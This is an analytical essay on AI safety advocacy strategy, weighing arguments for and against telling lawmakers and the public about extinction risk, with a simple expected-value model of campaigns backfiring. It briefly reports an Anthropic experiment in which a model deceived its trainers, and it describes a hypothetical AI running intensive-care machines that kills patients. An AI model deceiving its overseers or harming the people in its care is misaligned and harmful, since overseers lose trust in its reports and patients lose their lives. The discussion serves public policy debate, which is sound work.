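| Biological risk | Word search | 32 | 2% |
| "Superintelligence" | Word search | 15 | 1% |
| "Artificial general intelligence" | Word search | 15 | 1% |
| Extinction, disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence | AI model reading 64 flagged submissions | About 9 | 0.6% |
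| "Takeover" | Word search | 1 | Under 0.1% |

The low numbers are weak evidence of self-censorship, although the head of CeSIA interprets them that way. The submissions came from bodies as varied as the African Union, South Korea's AI Safety Institute and the G20 Interfaith Forum, and most of the people who wrote them had probably never belonged to the AI safety community. A 2025 count by McAleese, which CeSIA's head cites, found roughly 45 non-technical organisations working on AI safety governance. If all of them had written in, they would have supplied only 3% of the submissions. The low numbers mainly show that the idea of AI takeover hasn't spread far among people who write to the UN about AI.

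A joint submission to another international consultation is better evidence, because a participant has described the discussions behind it. About ten civil society organisations wrote it, most of which had signed a public call for "red lines" that AI must not cross. The final text refers to unacceptable risks but names none, not even cyberattacks. The organisations wanted it to get them access to officials, and feared that officials who disagreed about one risk would dismiss the whole submission. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, argued for naming the risks, and then sent its own submission instead. Its head still calls the others thoughtful people making a defensible bet.

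*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* also claims that, of the think tanks whose staff discuss existential risk freely in private, almost all obscure it in public. The post doesn't name them, so nobody else can check the claim. It is more convincing about CeSIA itself, which removed the page about risks from its website after somebody argued that this would make it look more institutional. CeSIA's head now thinks it was a mistake to remove that page and to cut the detailed explanation of the risks from the red lines campaign's FAQ.

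Green-Lowe ran into the same caution when he decided not to publish his list. Some groups on it that he thought focused on catastrophic risk tried hard to look like mainstream think tanks covering many subjects, and others wanted to avoid attacks from politicians such as Senator Ted Cruz. He thought the disguise failed because politicians who believed it would have no reason to call the group in an AI emergency, and those who saw through it would have no reason to trust the group.

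### Alfour's spectre

Gabriel Alfour, who designed ControlAI's programme of briefing lawmakers, offers the harshest explanation. In *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, published in February 2026, he argues that for a decade the community has kept inventing respectable alternatives to telling the public and politicians about extinction. A worried investor can put money into Anthropic, an engineer can join an AI company's safety team or a group that tests models, and a policy analyst can work at a think tank that rarely mentions extinction to policymakers. A philanthropist can fund any of these.

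Alfour calls this pattern the Spectre, which he describes as a dynamic rather than a person or group. He attributes it to fear, a taste for plans that are "too-clever-by-half", the ambition to build AGI, and the self-interest of people entangled with AI companies. He writes that it feels like professionalism from the inside. He admits that ControlAI once worked this way too, running short campaigns on several subjects, including deepfakes, to get started with funding.

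He reports that lawmakers listened when ControlAI told them about extinction. This helps show whether the advice to avoid the subject was right, but not why people gave it. For their motives, he relies on his own experience. Experts told him that politicians couldn't hear about extinction, and when he was raising money, people repeatedly asked why he didn't choose a less problematic project. He names none of them, so it is hard to tell whether they had thought through their disagreement or were making excuses.

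Several readers objected that the other work was useful. One had found a speech on superintelligence by a British MP who signed ControlAI's statement. Much of the speech was about experiments by Apollo Research, the kind of testing group that Alfour treats as a diversion. Another thought that a good physicist entering the field should probably study how AI models work, and that lawmakers would be harder to convince without such research. A third described a motive that Alfour had left out. This reader found the arguments for catastrophe solid, but wondered whether the view might be absurd because so many people thought it was, and disliked the control over computers and private life that stopping AI might require.

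The theory is also too easy to confirm. If any project other than telling people about extinction counts as the Spectre's work, then finding such projects doesn't show why people chose them. Alfour replied that his point was narrower. He said that a cluster of organisations had deliberately avoided mentioning extinction, and that people who believe in that danger and work on AI policy without making their belief clear are being dishonest. That moral charge doesn't depend on their motives or on whether their approach works.

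Transformer has made almost the opposite criticism, suggesting that the community was wrong to sound the alarm before it had built a broad coalition that could turn people's anxiety and anger into political action.

### How good the evidence is for each motive

There is surprisingly little evidence of contempt towards the public, and most of it consists of people describing other people's opinions. Some advocates also have doubts about persuasion. The head of CeSIA, who wants far more advocacy, expects a single half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff to achieve almost nothing, and concludes that advocates must repeat themselves.

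Officials probably take the idea of losing control of AI more seriously than some people may have assumed. IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that over half of the respondents put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at or above the level they found acceptable. That includes those who thought the risk just tolerable, and people who agree to answer a survey about AI may worry about it more than their colleagues do, but many respondents clearly took the risk seriously.

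Fear of backfire has more support as an explanation, because donors have given it as a reason and their spending is consistent with it. Open Philanthropy's official said that most people in AI policy were personally left of centre, as were most of their contacts, and that work with conservatives was therefore especially urgent. But a donor's own preferences can affect spending in the same way as fear of backfire. Critics said that Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main source of money, wouldn't pay for anything even slightly right of centre. The official called that an exaggeration but confirmed that Good Ventures didn't consider itself the right funder for some advocacy of this kind. The official said other donors had millions of dollars available for it but lacked good proposals to fund.

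Temperament is a plausible reason for the reluctance, but nobody has measured its effect. Green-Lowe reviewed the backgrounds of AI safety grantmakers and counted four academic-style thinkers for every political advocate, which might make them more comfortable judging research. The head of CeSIA thinks many technical people have learned to feel helpless about politics, and calls the need for more human contact "bad news for us introverts". People who stay in research can reply that they would be unhappy and mediocre as lobbyists. Still, AE Studio found that alignment researchers underestimated how much their community valued "softer" skills and overestimated how much it valued intelligence, so sociable people may be more welcome than they expect.

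Concern for respectability is the best documented of these motives, because a participant has explained the reasoning behind two specific decisions, the joint submission and CeSIA's deleted page. The field also had grounds for worry. The AI professor David Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed it as "very fringe", and another researcher compared their suspicion to what people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

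Those accused of hiding their fears answer that they have stated them openly. On X, Rob Bensinger of MIRI accused effective altruists, especially people around Anthropic and Open Philanthropy, of playing down their concerns to gain influence. Scott Alexander replied that Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy, had publicly put his probability of doom at 50%, and that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Bensinger later apologised for implying that the charge applied to all of Open Philanthropy's staff. Alexander's reply is a good defence of the two men he named, but not of an organisation whose staff discuss extinction in private and leave it out of their reports.

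The ties to AI companies are real, but it is much harder to show that they kept anyone quiet. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to one of its founders, and Dustin Moskovitz, the donor behind Good Ventures, has invested in the company. *What just happened?* argues that alignment researchers played a major role in making AI more powerful, and helped the three leading companies push towards AGI in the name of safety. People with such ties might well dislike a campaign to halt their friends' work, but the reluctance is older than most of these companies. Yudkowsky doubted mass politics in 2008, and MIRI cut its public outreach in 2013, two years before OpenAI was founded. Company ties may have prolonged a reluctance that began for other reasons.

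The Open Philanthropy official denied going easy on the industry, writing that the leading companies were creating "enormous risks to humanity" and that grantees criticised them too rarely. A colleague collected examples of staff and grantees criticising the companies. A better test would ask people with and without company ties in private how worried they are about the same risk, then compare what the two groups say about it in public.

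## The arguments against broad outreach, and the replies

The old reluctance to do outreach could have been right even if some of its motives were poor. Several critics of outreach take the prospect of very powerful AI seriously, so showing that the danger is real doesn't answer them. They think a campaign could win attention and still leave the world no safer, or make it more dangerous.

### Simple messages and changing demands

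The most detailed case against a popular movement is Anton Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025. Leicht argues that few people will join because of complicated arguments about loss of control, so organisers will have to appeal to worries about jobs, inequality, the environment or big technology companies, and make very simple claims. He saw an early sign of this in the title of MIRI's book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which came out two weeks later.

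Leicht thinks the right policy changes whenever the technology does, so simple claims can do harm. The right policy depends, for example, on how close Chinese models are to American ones, and on how much of a model's ability comes from its training. A movement that had formed to demand a pause at the level of GPT-4, or rules for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, would now be defending an unworkable policy. A small group of experts can drop a demand quickly, but a movement's members may feel betrayed if their leaders do the same. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count road deaths. The leaders of an AI movement would have no agreed measure to justify such a change, because nobody can see the risk of extinction fall.

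Leicht expects politicians to respond with laws that satisfy public demand for "AI regulation" without reducing the danger. Leicht also expects more popular causes to take over the movement. *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* describes a similar takeover of the name "AI safety", which groups with smaller concerns than extinction soon adopted.

PauseAI responds with a demand that doesn't depend on technical details. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Holly Elmore (2025), who founded PauseAI US, argues for a simple default of pausing the development of more capable AI until safety research and regulation catch up. She argues that people can support this without understanding how the models work, and that it makes sense whether the main danger is misuse or loss of control. But a law would still have to define which models to pause, and that definition could go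 out of date as quickly as the old thresholds did.

Brexit is a weaker example than Leicht suggests. The Leave campaign united people with different grievances behind one demand. He takes the UK Independence Party's poor results after the referendum as a sign that such a coalition can't move on to another demand. But Nigel Farage, the party's former leader, later gathered many of the same voters in a new party that campaigned on immigration. Supporters evidently can follow a leader from one demand to the next, though this doesn't make the next demand good policy.

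Others accept that a movement would need people with different worries, and see this as an advantage. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* recommends going to unions, churches and town halls and building coalitions around shared concerns, such as concentrated power. Transformer also favours a broader base. Leicht would instead support narrow groups with their own constituencies, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. These groups are harder to capture because they don't claim to represent AI safety as a whole. But they start with the mismatch he fears in a broad movement, since a law against such material does little about superintelligence.

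Leicht's main prediction is wrong if the bills that follow a campaign contain measures that safety researchers would have chosen and the campaigners revise their demands when the researchers change their minds. He is right if lawmakers instead respond to a campaign about extinction with rules on some easier subject.

### Credibility and access

Leicht also thinks organised outreach could discredit support that already exists. In 2025, 99 US senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a bill. He believes they did so partly because the opposition, which included the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, looked spontaneous. If AI safety donors had paid organisers to stir it up, the industry's allies could have dismissed it as astroturf, a campaign posing as a grassroots one. Supporters of movement-building reply that a voter counts the same whoever persuaded them. Leicht answers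 that a politician who hears from 5,000 angry people cares less about their votes than about how many others feel the same way, which is harder to judge if somebody recruited the 5,000.

He expects expert advisers to suffer too. Most people know very little about AI safety, so a badly judged protest could become the main thing they know about it. He accepts that confrontational activists can help moderates, but only if outsiders can tell the two groups apart, which is difficult when the same donors fund both.

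Even the head of CeSIA calls the loss of access a real problem. According to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, CeSIA gets into technical and diplomatic meetings partly because officials see it as a serious organisation, and groups that only campaign hit a "glass ceiling" in international institutions. The post proposes that some groups work inside institutions and others outside, as in older policy fields. Dividing the work this way is easier in a large field. The UN's climate body has admitted 3,907 non-governmental organisations as observers, but AI safety has only a few dozen policy groups, and an official who dislikes one can easily find out which others share its donors.

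Some officials may object to who is making the argument more than to the argument itself. The same post reports that after an AI summit in Delhi, the policy analyst Dean Ball said people in global policy circles considered it impolite to talk about very powerful AI because they saw "AGI" as an American imperialist idea. Ball still changed some minds there with a report. CeSIA's head concludes that the field needs advocates who are independent of American companies.

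Organisations could test much of this with their own records. If groups that begin to campaign openly get fewer meetings with officials in the following year than similar groups that don't, campaigning does reduce access. Organisations could also send officials the same meeting request, adding a line about the sender's public campaigning to a random half of the letters.

### Party lines

Donors have long feared that publicity will polarise the issue. Governments have dealt with some dangers, including asteroids, with little public argument. But once an issue becomes prominent, voters who know little about it may follow their party's leaders. Polarisation would hurt MIRI and ControlAI most, because they want an international agreement, and a treaty needs two-thirds of the US Senate, far more than either party usually holds.

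One argument against broad outreach is that it could make AI policy partisan. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* replies that it already is. That doesn't fully answer the concern, because a moderate division can still become much deeper. But an issue that neither party cares about doesn't get a law either, so keeping AI policy obscure also has a downside.

It is also unclear which party would adopt the cause. Ball told 80,000 Hours that "AI doomers" fit in better on the American right than on the left. Progressive critics, he said, dislike the big technology companies too much to believe that these companies are about to do anything important. If he is right, the fear of extinction doesn't yet follow party lines, and campaigners who recruit from both parties early might help keep the issue from becoming partisan.

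A campaign could choose at random which states to work in first, to test whether its outreach was dividing the parties. Outreach would be the likely cause if the gap between the parties then grew faster in those states than in the others, while national politics would better explain a gap that grew at the same rate everywhere.

### Warnings that help the builders

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, gives a more general reason to expect outreach to backfire. His essay *On Pessimization* describes how people can bring about the opposite of their goal. An enemy may cause this deliberately, or a movement may come to depend on the problem it was founded to solve. It can also happen innocently, because people who warn against something have to describe it, and the description may interest someone who wants it. A campaign against mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules) might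 give someone the idea of making it. Ngo thinks this is most likely when campaigners have no good proposals for what listeners should do. He blames early warnings about AI for some of the energy that went into founding AGI companies.

In reply, *“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure* argues that Ngo compares activists with an imaginary group that makes no mistakes. Activists usually work against strong incentives, so they often lose, and outsiders may then blame them for the defeat. The fairer comparison is with whoever would have taken their place. It suggests that without the AI safety community, most people thinking about advanced AI would have been optimistic futurists who hardly noticed the risks. Ngo agreed that people could use his concept to demoralise anyone who tries something difficult and fails. He added that if he can't describe its mechanisms more precisely, that should count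 against the idea.

That reply is a good defence of the community's past choices, but campaigners also need to know whom the next warning will reach. Few ordinary voters will found an AI company, but officials who come to believe in superintelligence may want their own country to have it first. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* recalls that Soviet advances made little impression on most Americans until the Sputnik satellite frightened them in 1957 and set off the space race. CeSIA's head reports that Anthropic's Mythos model led to a big push for technological "sovereignty" in the EU, while safety seemed to become even less of a priority. The EU was reacting to a new model, not a campaign, but a briefing that impresses officials with AI's power could have the same effect.

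*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* accepts part of Ngo's argument and says the main mistake is to raise awareness without asking for anything. Campaigners now have specific requests, such as enforcing the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. To find out whether making such requests is enough, campaigners could record what politicians do in the year after a briefing, including whether they ask for more spending on a national AI programme. A politician who signs a statement about extinction and then votes to speed up AI development should not count as a success.

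### Laws that come too early

Ball worries about outreach that succeeds too soon, because early rules shape what comes later and are hard to undo. "Regulation invites path dependency," he said. He was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and now works at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. In September 2025 he told Rob Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that superintelligence was 80–90% likely within 20 years. He considered AI-assisted biological weapons a real threat, but thought AI was unlikely to turn on humanity by itself.

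Ball's example is open models, which anyone can download and run. A government that feared rogue AI might restrict them. Ball worries more about the power of an AI company worth $50 trillion, which open models could help limit by giving many people access to good AI. Restricting them would then remove a remedy for the danger he considers more serious. He concedes that open models might turn out to be terrible, but says nobody knows enough yet to take big steps. He also expects rules based on the computing power used in training to become outdated, and would prefer to regulate companies.

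Ball supports some regulation. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. A year later, after new "reasoning" models had impressed him, he supported its successor, SB 53. He favours measures that would be useful in many possible futures, such as the rules he worked on as an official for screening customers who order synthetic DNA.

One reply is that the effects of delay can be irreversible too. Companies become richer and more influential while governments wait, and nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it. Laws can also be easy to correct if they expire after a few years or let a regulator change the thresholds. LawAI, a legal research group, planned to emphasise policies that preserve flexibility, or "radical optionality", in its 2026 work. Ball's argument also applies to his own proposal in *Be It Enacted* for a federal law to override state rules on AI.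 Such a law could stop states from trying something better if Congress made a mistake.

The argument applies most strongly to a broad ban. In November 2025 Ball debated Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. According to Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, they debated whether to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The ban would be temporary in principle, but someone would have to decide when enough scientists agreed.

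The first AI laws will soon provide evidence about lock-in. If legislators update them within a year or two of experts agreeing that a threshold is obsolete, early mistakes are tolerable. If the obsolete rules stay in force, or companies use them to keep competitors out, Ball's warning deserves much more weight.

CeSIA's head thinks the disagreement depends mainly on how likely disaster is. On this view, if the chance of an AI takeover is about 50%, doing nothing is far riskier than locking in a bad law.

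### How likely outreach must be to help

That conclusion doesn't follow from a high risk alone. Suppose a campaign has a probability *p* of helping, and that if it helps it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points. Otherwise it backfires and raises the chance by 4 points. The expected reduction in risk, in percentage points, is

2*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 4.

This is positive only when *p* is greater than two-thirds. A campaigner who is 60% sure of helping should therefore call off the campaign, because on average it would raise the risk by 0.4 points.

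More generally, if success lowers the risk by *B* and backfire raises it by *H*, the campaign is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *H*/(*B* + *H*). The table keeps the benefit at 2 points and changes only the harm.

| Harm if the campaign backfires | Chance of success needed | Expected change in risk if that chance is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | More than 20% | Falls by 1.0 point |
| 1 point | More than 33% | Falls by 0.8 points |
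| 2 points | More than 50% | Falls by 0.4 points |
| 4 points | More than 67% | Rises by 0.4 points |
| 8 points | More than 80% | Rises by 2.0 points |

So two people who agree that a campaign will probably work can disagree about whether to run it, because one of them imagines a worse failure. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Most campaigns may have no effect, which would shrink the expected result but not change how the possible good compares with the possible harm. If backfire would do twice as much harm as success would do good, success still has to be more than twice as likely as backfire for the campaign to do more good than harm on average.

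Now suppose the effect is proportional to the existing risk, so that a successful campaign removes 4% of it and a failed one adds 8%. For someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50%, these are the original 2 points and 4 points. For someone who puts it at 5%, they are 0.2 and 0.4. For both people, the campaign lowers expected risk only if *p* is greater than two-thirds. If *p* is only 60%, the first person expects the campaign to add 0.4 points of risk and the second expects 0.04, so the person who is more afraid of AI has ten times as much reason to cancel it.

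A high estimate of doom helps the case for outreach when it leaves little room for the risk to rise. If the chance of catastrophe is already 99%, a backfire can add at most one percentage point, so a campaign that would remove two points if it succeeded needs only a one-in-three chance of success to break even. MIRI's reasoning is similar. MIRI expects political efforts to fail but rates every other plan lower.

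The estimated risk of extinction also matters when a backfire does harm unrelated to safety, such as slowing economic growth or delaying a medicine. Those losses don't increase with the risk of extinction, so a large enough risk outweighs them. CeSIA's head therefore has a good reply to people who mainly fear that early laws will hold back useful technology. But Ball fears that such laws could help bring about the world they were meant to prevent, and a higher risk of extinction makes that mistake worse.

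Campaigners can sometimes limit the harm by running a trial in one region, with an agreement to stop if the parties begin to divide over the issue. This might reduce the possible damage from 4 points to 1, which would lower the necessary chance of success from two-thirds to one-third. A trial gives less protection against damage that spreads by itself. For example, if a briefing persuades one government to race for superintelligence, others may follow.

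### Distraction from present harms

Some critics reject the premise that extinction deserves so much attention. Shortly after the Center for AI Safety's statement, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* (July 2023) that rogue AI was extremely unlikely to kill everyone, because AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. In their view, replacing those people would require a fully automated economy, and humans would have many chances to intervene while it was being built.

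They supported some research on extinction but objected to making it a global priority. Governments can pass only so many laws each year, and researchers and donors have limited time and money. People copy one another's concerns, so public attention tends to focus on a few subjects. Rules meant for superintelligence could also interfere with other goals. For example, limits on releasing open models might make AI less transparent and monopolies harder to prevent. Ball has a similar worry about open models, although his politics are very different.

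AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) makes a newer version of the argument, focused on money. It points out that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to alignment-focused safety research, and argues that treating superintelligence as destiny pushes aside questions such as democratic governance. The sum is large, but it doesn't show that work on present harms lost funding, because a donor who wants to prevent extinction might otherwise have paid for research on pandemics.

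Events in 2023 gave little sign of a simple trade-off between attention to extinction risk and attention to present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the extinction statement, covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as catastrophic risks. Two days later, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work that mostly concerned present harms. They might have done more if nobody had mentioned extinction, but the critics have not shown this.

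*We are fighting a shared battle* argues that the two camps should work together because the same few companies are responsible for both kinds of harm. An alliance is easiest where both sides want the same law, such as one requiring outside audits. Agreeing on open models is harder, because one side may see them as a danger and the other as a protection against monopoly.

Survey experiments can test whether a message about extinction makes readers care less about other harms, but not whether legislatures spend less time on those harms. To measure that, researchers could count hearings and bills on present harms before and after lawmakers took up extinction, and compare the trend with that in countries where lawmakers ignored it. If they found a trade-off, whether it was a mistake would still depend on how likely extinction is.

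### Waiting for a warning shot

Another objection is that it is too early for outreach to be efficient. If AI causes a smaller disaster first, a few days of news might persuade more people than years of meetings. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* rejects this argument but acknowledges that aviation safety rules mostly followed a string of crashes, and that nuclear power safety rules followed the accident at Three Mile Island. *Preparing for a warning shot* notes that early arguments about AI often assumed there would be no such warning, which now looks less certain. The warning might not have to be a disaster. A contributor to *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* hopes that researchers could catch an AI behaving very badly and turn the evidence into a demonstration that would convince politicians and generals.

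Elmore finds it callous to hope for a disaster, and doubts that the cause of one would be obvious. She imagines an AI that runs intensive care machines, decides its patients would be better off dead, and kills several thousand of them. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update, while a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest, and some people are asking whether the hospitals should have kept such patients alive.

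Elmore argues that an incident can work as a warning only if people already believe that something like it would show AI to be dangerous, recognise it quickly, and know what to do next. The essayist Gwern similarly writes that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Elmore's own warning shot was ChatGPT, which led her to leave her job and found PauseAI US within months. She thinks it affected her so strongly because she had spent years considering what it would mean if a computer could hold a conversation.

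In her most telling example, she says that before ChatGPT everyone in AI safety agreed they would want to shut down AI development if they saw a model deceiving its trainers. When an experiment at Anthropic found such behaviour, they argued about whether it was what they had meant. The public was unlikely to draw a conclusion that specialists couldn't agree on.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, published in 2026, goes further and examines whether a disaster would turn people against AI development at all. Its authors already support a halt, but their examples are useful. After an AI-assisted pandemic, investigators might never find out where the disease came from, let alone whether AI had helped to create it, and governments would probably want more AI for medical research. AI's role in a cyberattack might be easier to prove, but the victims would then want AI to defend themselves.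 A cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, but AI's contribution remained unconfirmed. After Mythos, officials also asked CeSIA's head whether the whole thing was "just hype".

Some of Elmore's readers thought she had attacked a weak version of the argument. One pointed to research suggesting that policy often changes in bursts after a shock, and another preferred the term "windows of opportunity". Campaigners who expect such a window would still prepare, but might keep detailed proposals in reserve and avoid statements that would reduce their influence today but sound reasonable after an incident. Elmore agreed with this advice, but replied that some of the movement must still do the slow work of persuasion first. The choice is harder for an organisation that can't do both, because blunt statements that damage its credibility now may help people understand the incident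 later.

*Warning shots a theory* suggests that politicians may act on AI without a disaster first, once they understand that it could kill them along with everyone else. In other fields they could wait for a disaster because their own lives were seldom at stake. This is a reason to brief them early, if knowing about the danger is enough to make them care.

The next serious incident could help to settle whether to brief lawmakers early or wait, if campaigners prepare for it. They could brief a random half of a group of lawmakers first, then compare how the two halves respond to the incident. If the briefed lawmakers are quicker to see the connection with loss of control and to propose limits on AI, the early briefings were worth doing. If both halves respond in the same way, waiting would have saved effort, as long as the incident came early enough for anyone to act on it.

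## The arguments for broad outreach, and the replies

Supporters of broad outreach make several arguments, and some can hold even if others fail. For example, if lawmakers already know about the danger, informing them achieves little, but pressuring them may still be worthwhile. Some supporters also think people should hear about the risk even if telling them changes nothing.

### Most people have never heard the case

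Gabriel Alfour writes in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* that most of the lawmakers ControlAI meets have not heard of AGI, superintelligence or the risk of extinction, and that most other people haven't either. He also thinks that people who hear about the risk naturally care about it. If he is right on both points, campaigners need more chances to inform people, and organisations that worry about sounding respectable are working on the wrong problem.

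His sequence of attention, information, persuasion and action follows from this. ControlAI gets attention by advertising to the public and sending unsolicited emails to politicians. It then briefs the politicians in person, and Alfour most often shows them the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, although he admits it is getting old and its signatories have since become less explicit. ControlAI more or less skips persuasion. Action takes more work, because a single legislator has little power and the group must find something useful for each one to do. Alfour would postpone discussing the Overton window or practical compromises until campaigners have informed every politician.

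The head of CeSIA has a similar impression, estimating in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that at least a third of the policymakers they have met in international forums don't know that serious people consider AI a big problem. Both campaigners are generalising from their own meetings, but those meetings took place in different countries and institutions. The main contrary testimony is Dean Ball's account of the Delhi summit, where officials had heard of AGI and disapproved of the subject.

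Alfour's claim that persuasion is easy is more doubtful, and CeSIA's head doesn't share it. The CeSIA essay cites research by Broockman and Kalla on ten-minute doorstep conversations, a method with an unusually good record of changing minds. The conversations moved attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, roughly enough to take someone from the 50th percentile to the 53rd. A lawmaker who has never thought about superintelligence may move further than a voter with settled opinions. That is a reason to expect a good first meeting, but it doesn't show that the lawmaker will stay committed.

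ControlAI cites lawmakers' signatures on its statement as evidence that outreach works. By February 2026 it had briefed more than 150 UK lawmakers, and 112 supported its campaign. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, 125 lawmakers supported the campaign by May. In July, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that London politicians increasingly thought it should be.

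The statement says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, but its only request is that the government keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems, which a politician could want without fearing extinction. A critic on LessWrong counted 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the 112 supporters, and noted that 33 MPs had recently signed a motion about the harm chatbots might do to users' mental health. The critic also looked up what five of the 35 had said about AI and found only one speech on superintelligence. The total still impressed the head of CeSIA.

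The signatures are good evidence that the experts who told Alfour politicians wouldn't listen to warnings about extinction were wrong. They are much weaker evidence that politicians are easy to persuade, because these politicians gave up almost nothing by signing. A better test would be whether they vote for a measure that costs a large industry money.

### Pressure from outside

Politicians who aren't convinced may still give way to public pressure. Holly Elmore made an early version of this argument in 2023. Politicians need votes, and AI companies want a good reputation and light regulation, so a worried public gives both a reason to make concessions. She thought the AI safety community had neglected this kind of pressure because it had grown used to working from the inside.

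Elmore expected insiders to benefit too. Groups that test AI models for danger depend on the companies for access, so annoying those companies is risky. If the public were angry enough, she suggested, the companies might beg for an outside evaluation to ease the pressure. She had worked in animal advocacy, where some groups negotiate with meat producers while others protest against them. She thought the protests made the producers more willing to negotiate.

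She didn't think campaigners had to design the policy. A slogan such as "Pause AI" gives lawmakers a direction, which is to make companies prove a system safe before they build it. Even clumsy rules might help someone who wants AI development to slow down, because they can cause delays that most people count as a fault of regulation. Environmental reviews of American federal projects, for example, take 3.4 years on average.

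Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, attended the same protest outside Meta's San Francisco office as Elmore, with a sign that read "Careful Now". In *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, recorded afterwards, he accepted that pausing would be better than not pausing. But he was not convinced that *advocating* a pause would make the world better, because politics is chaotic and actions often have the opposite of their intended effect. Elmore answered that she knew a protest organiser with the reverse view, who was unsure about a pause but confident that calling for one was good. She said people who see the pause slogan mostly learn that AI is dangerous and that something can be done.

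Miles's doubt is reasonable, but it is as much a reason to avoid private meetings as public protests. He went on to wonder whether even explaining the danger to AI companies was safe, since it also tells them that AGI is possible and very powerful.

Others accept the need for pressure but dislike the demand for a pause. Clare (2023), in *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, pointed out that people who oppose new housing rarely say so. They ask for homes that are affordable, attractive and harmless to wildlife, which is hard to argue with. The equivalent for AI would be a rule that a company can't release an unusually large and surprising model until it proves the model safe. One commenter replied that if nobody knows how to prove this, the rule would amount to a pause. Another preferred the example of Extinction Rebellion, which demanded that Britain reach net-zero emissions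 by 2025. This commenter credited such demands with making the more moderate target of 2050 mainstream.

In *Press Play To Continue* (2026), Anton Leicht argued that the climate example might mislead, because radicals help moderates only when the moderates want a milder version of the same thing. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had just introduced a bill to stop the construction of data centres, and the Democratic senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman had rejected the whole idea within hours. Leicht expected other moderates to condemn the bill too, as an easy way to show that their own proposals weren't hostile to technology.

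Leicht also thinks a partial victory could be worse than none. A weak climate law still cuts some emissions, but a moratorium in the United States alone could send chips, money and researchers to countries where American voters have no influence. Safety campaigners would have trouble preventing this because nearly all their coalition allies would have more supporters and better lobbyists. An export ban or a limit on secret development inside the companies might be the first provision the coalition gives up to get a bill passed.

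Two senators' reactions on the day of a bill's launch are weak evidence about what moderates will propose after a year of pressure. Leicht's point about partial victories is more serious, and it should worry anyone campaigning for a national pause as a first step. It weakens Elmore's example of the evaluators less, because a company can open its models to outside testers without any new law. But a company will do that only if the public is worried about whether its models are safe. Anger about electricity bills would instead give it a reason to build its data centres elsewhere.

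### Saying it plainly

Many people who brief officials fear extinction but talk about more familiar concerns. Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, argued that this is a mistake. By courage he meant stating the real concern, which a speaker can do politely while accepting that the listener may disagree. He thought listeners notice when a speaker is embarrassed by a belief and treat it as embarrassing. He also thought they become suspicious when someone who expects a catastrophe proposes a measure as small as an annual report.

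Soares gives further reasons in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, on the website for his book with Yudkowsky. He writes that rules against deepfakes or AI-assisted bioterrorism would not stop anyone from building superintelligence, and that there may be too little time to lead officials gradually from these smaller problems to the larger one.

Soares's favourite evidence is a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. He had urged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he had a much bigger fear, that AI would improve itself until it became a superintelligence and wiped out humanity. He thought this could start within three years.

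Soares also described seeking endorsements for the book, whose title states its conclusion. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave qualified praise and one had no time. The qualified praise came from Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre. He doubted that AI was heading towards human extinction but wanted "prudent steps" against the worst outcomes, so even a sceptic had responded usefully to a blunt book.

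Soares also reported the failures. Few of the celebrities he emailed replied, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book in private, but none would then do so publicly, presumably because they still expected to suffer for speaking plainly. Nobody sent a more cautious book to a similar group of readers, so we can't tell how much of the praise was due to candour. The veto of California's SB 1047 didn't help resolve this question, because Soares thought the bill had been too timid and a friend who helped write it thought it had been slightly too bold.

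Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, agreed that people shouldn't sound ashamed of their views. But he understood Soares to be advising people to describe the issue to every audience exactly as they see it, and he called the strong version of that advice "obviously false". It annoys him when a speaker treats a disputed claim as obvious. He thought Washington had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares replied that congressional staff had been receptive since he began meeting them in the summer of 2023, and that some of the later change came from people who had been speaking bluntly all along. Under either explanation, blunt speech would be better received in 2025 than in 2023, so the timing doesn't show which is right.

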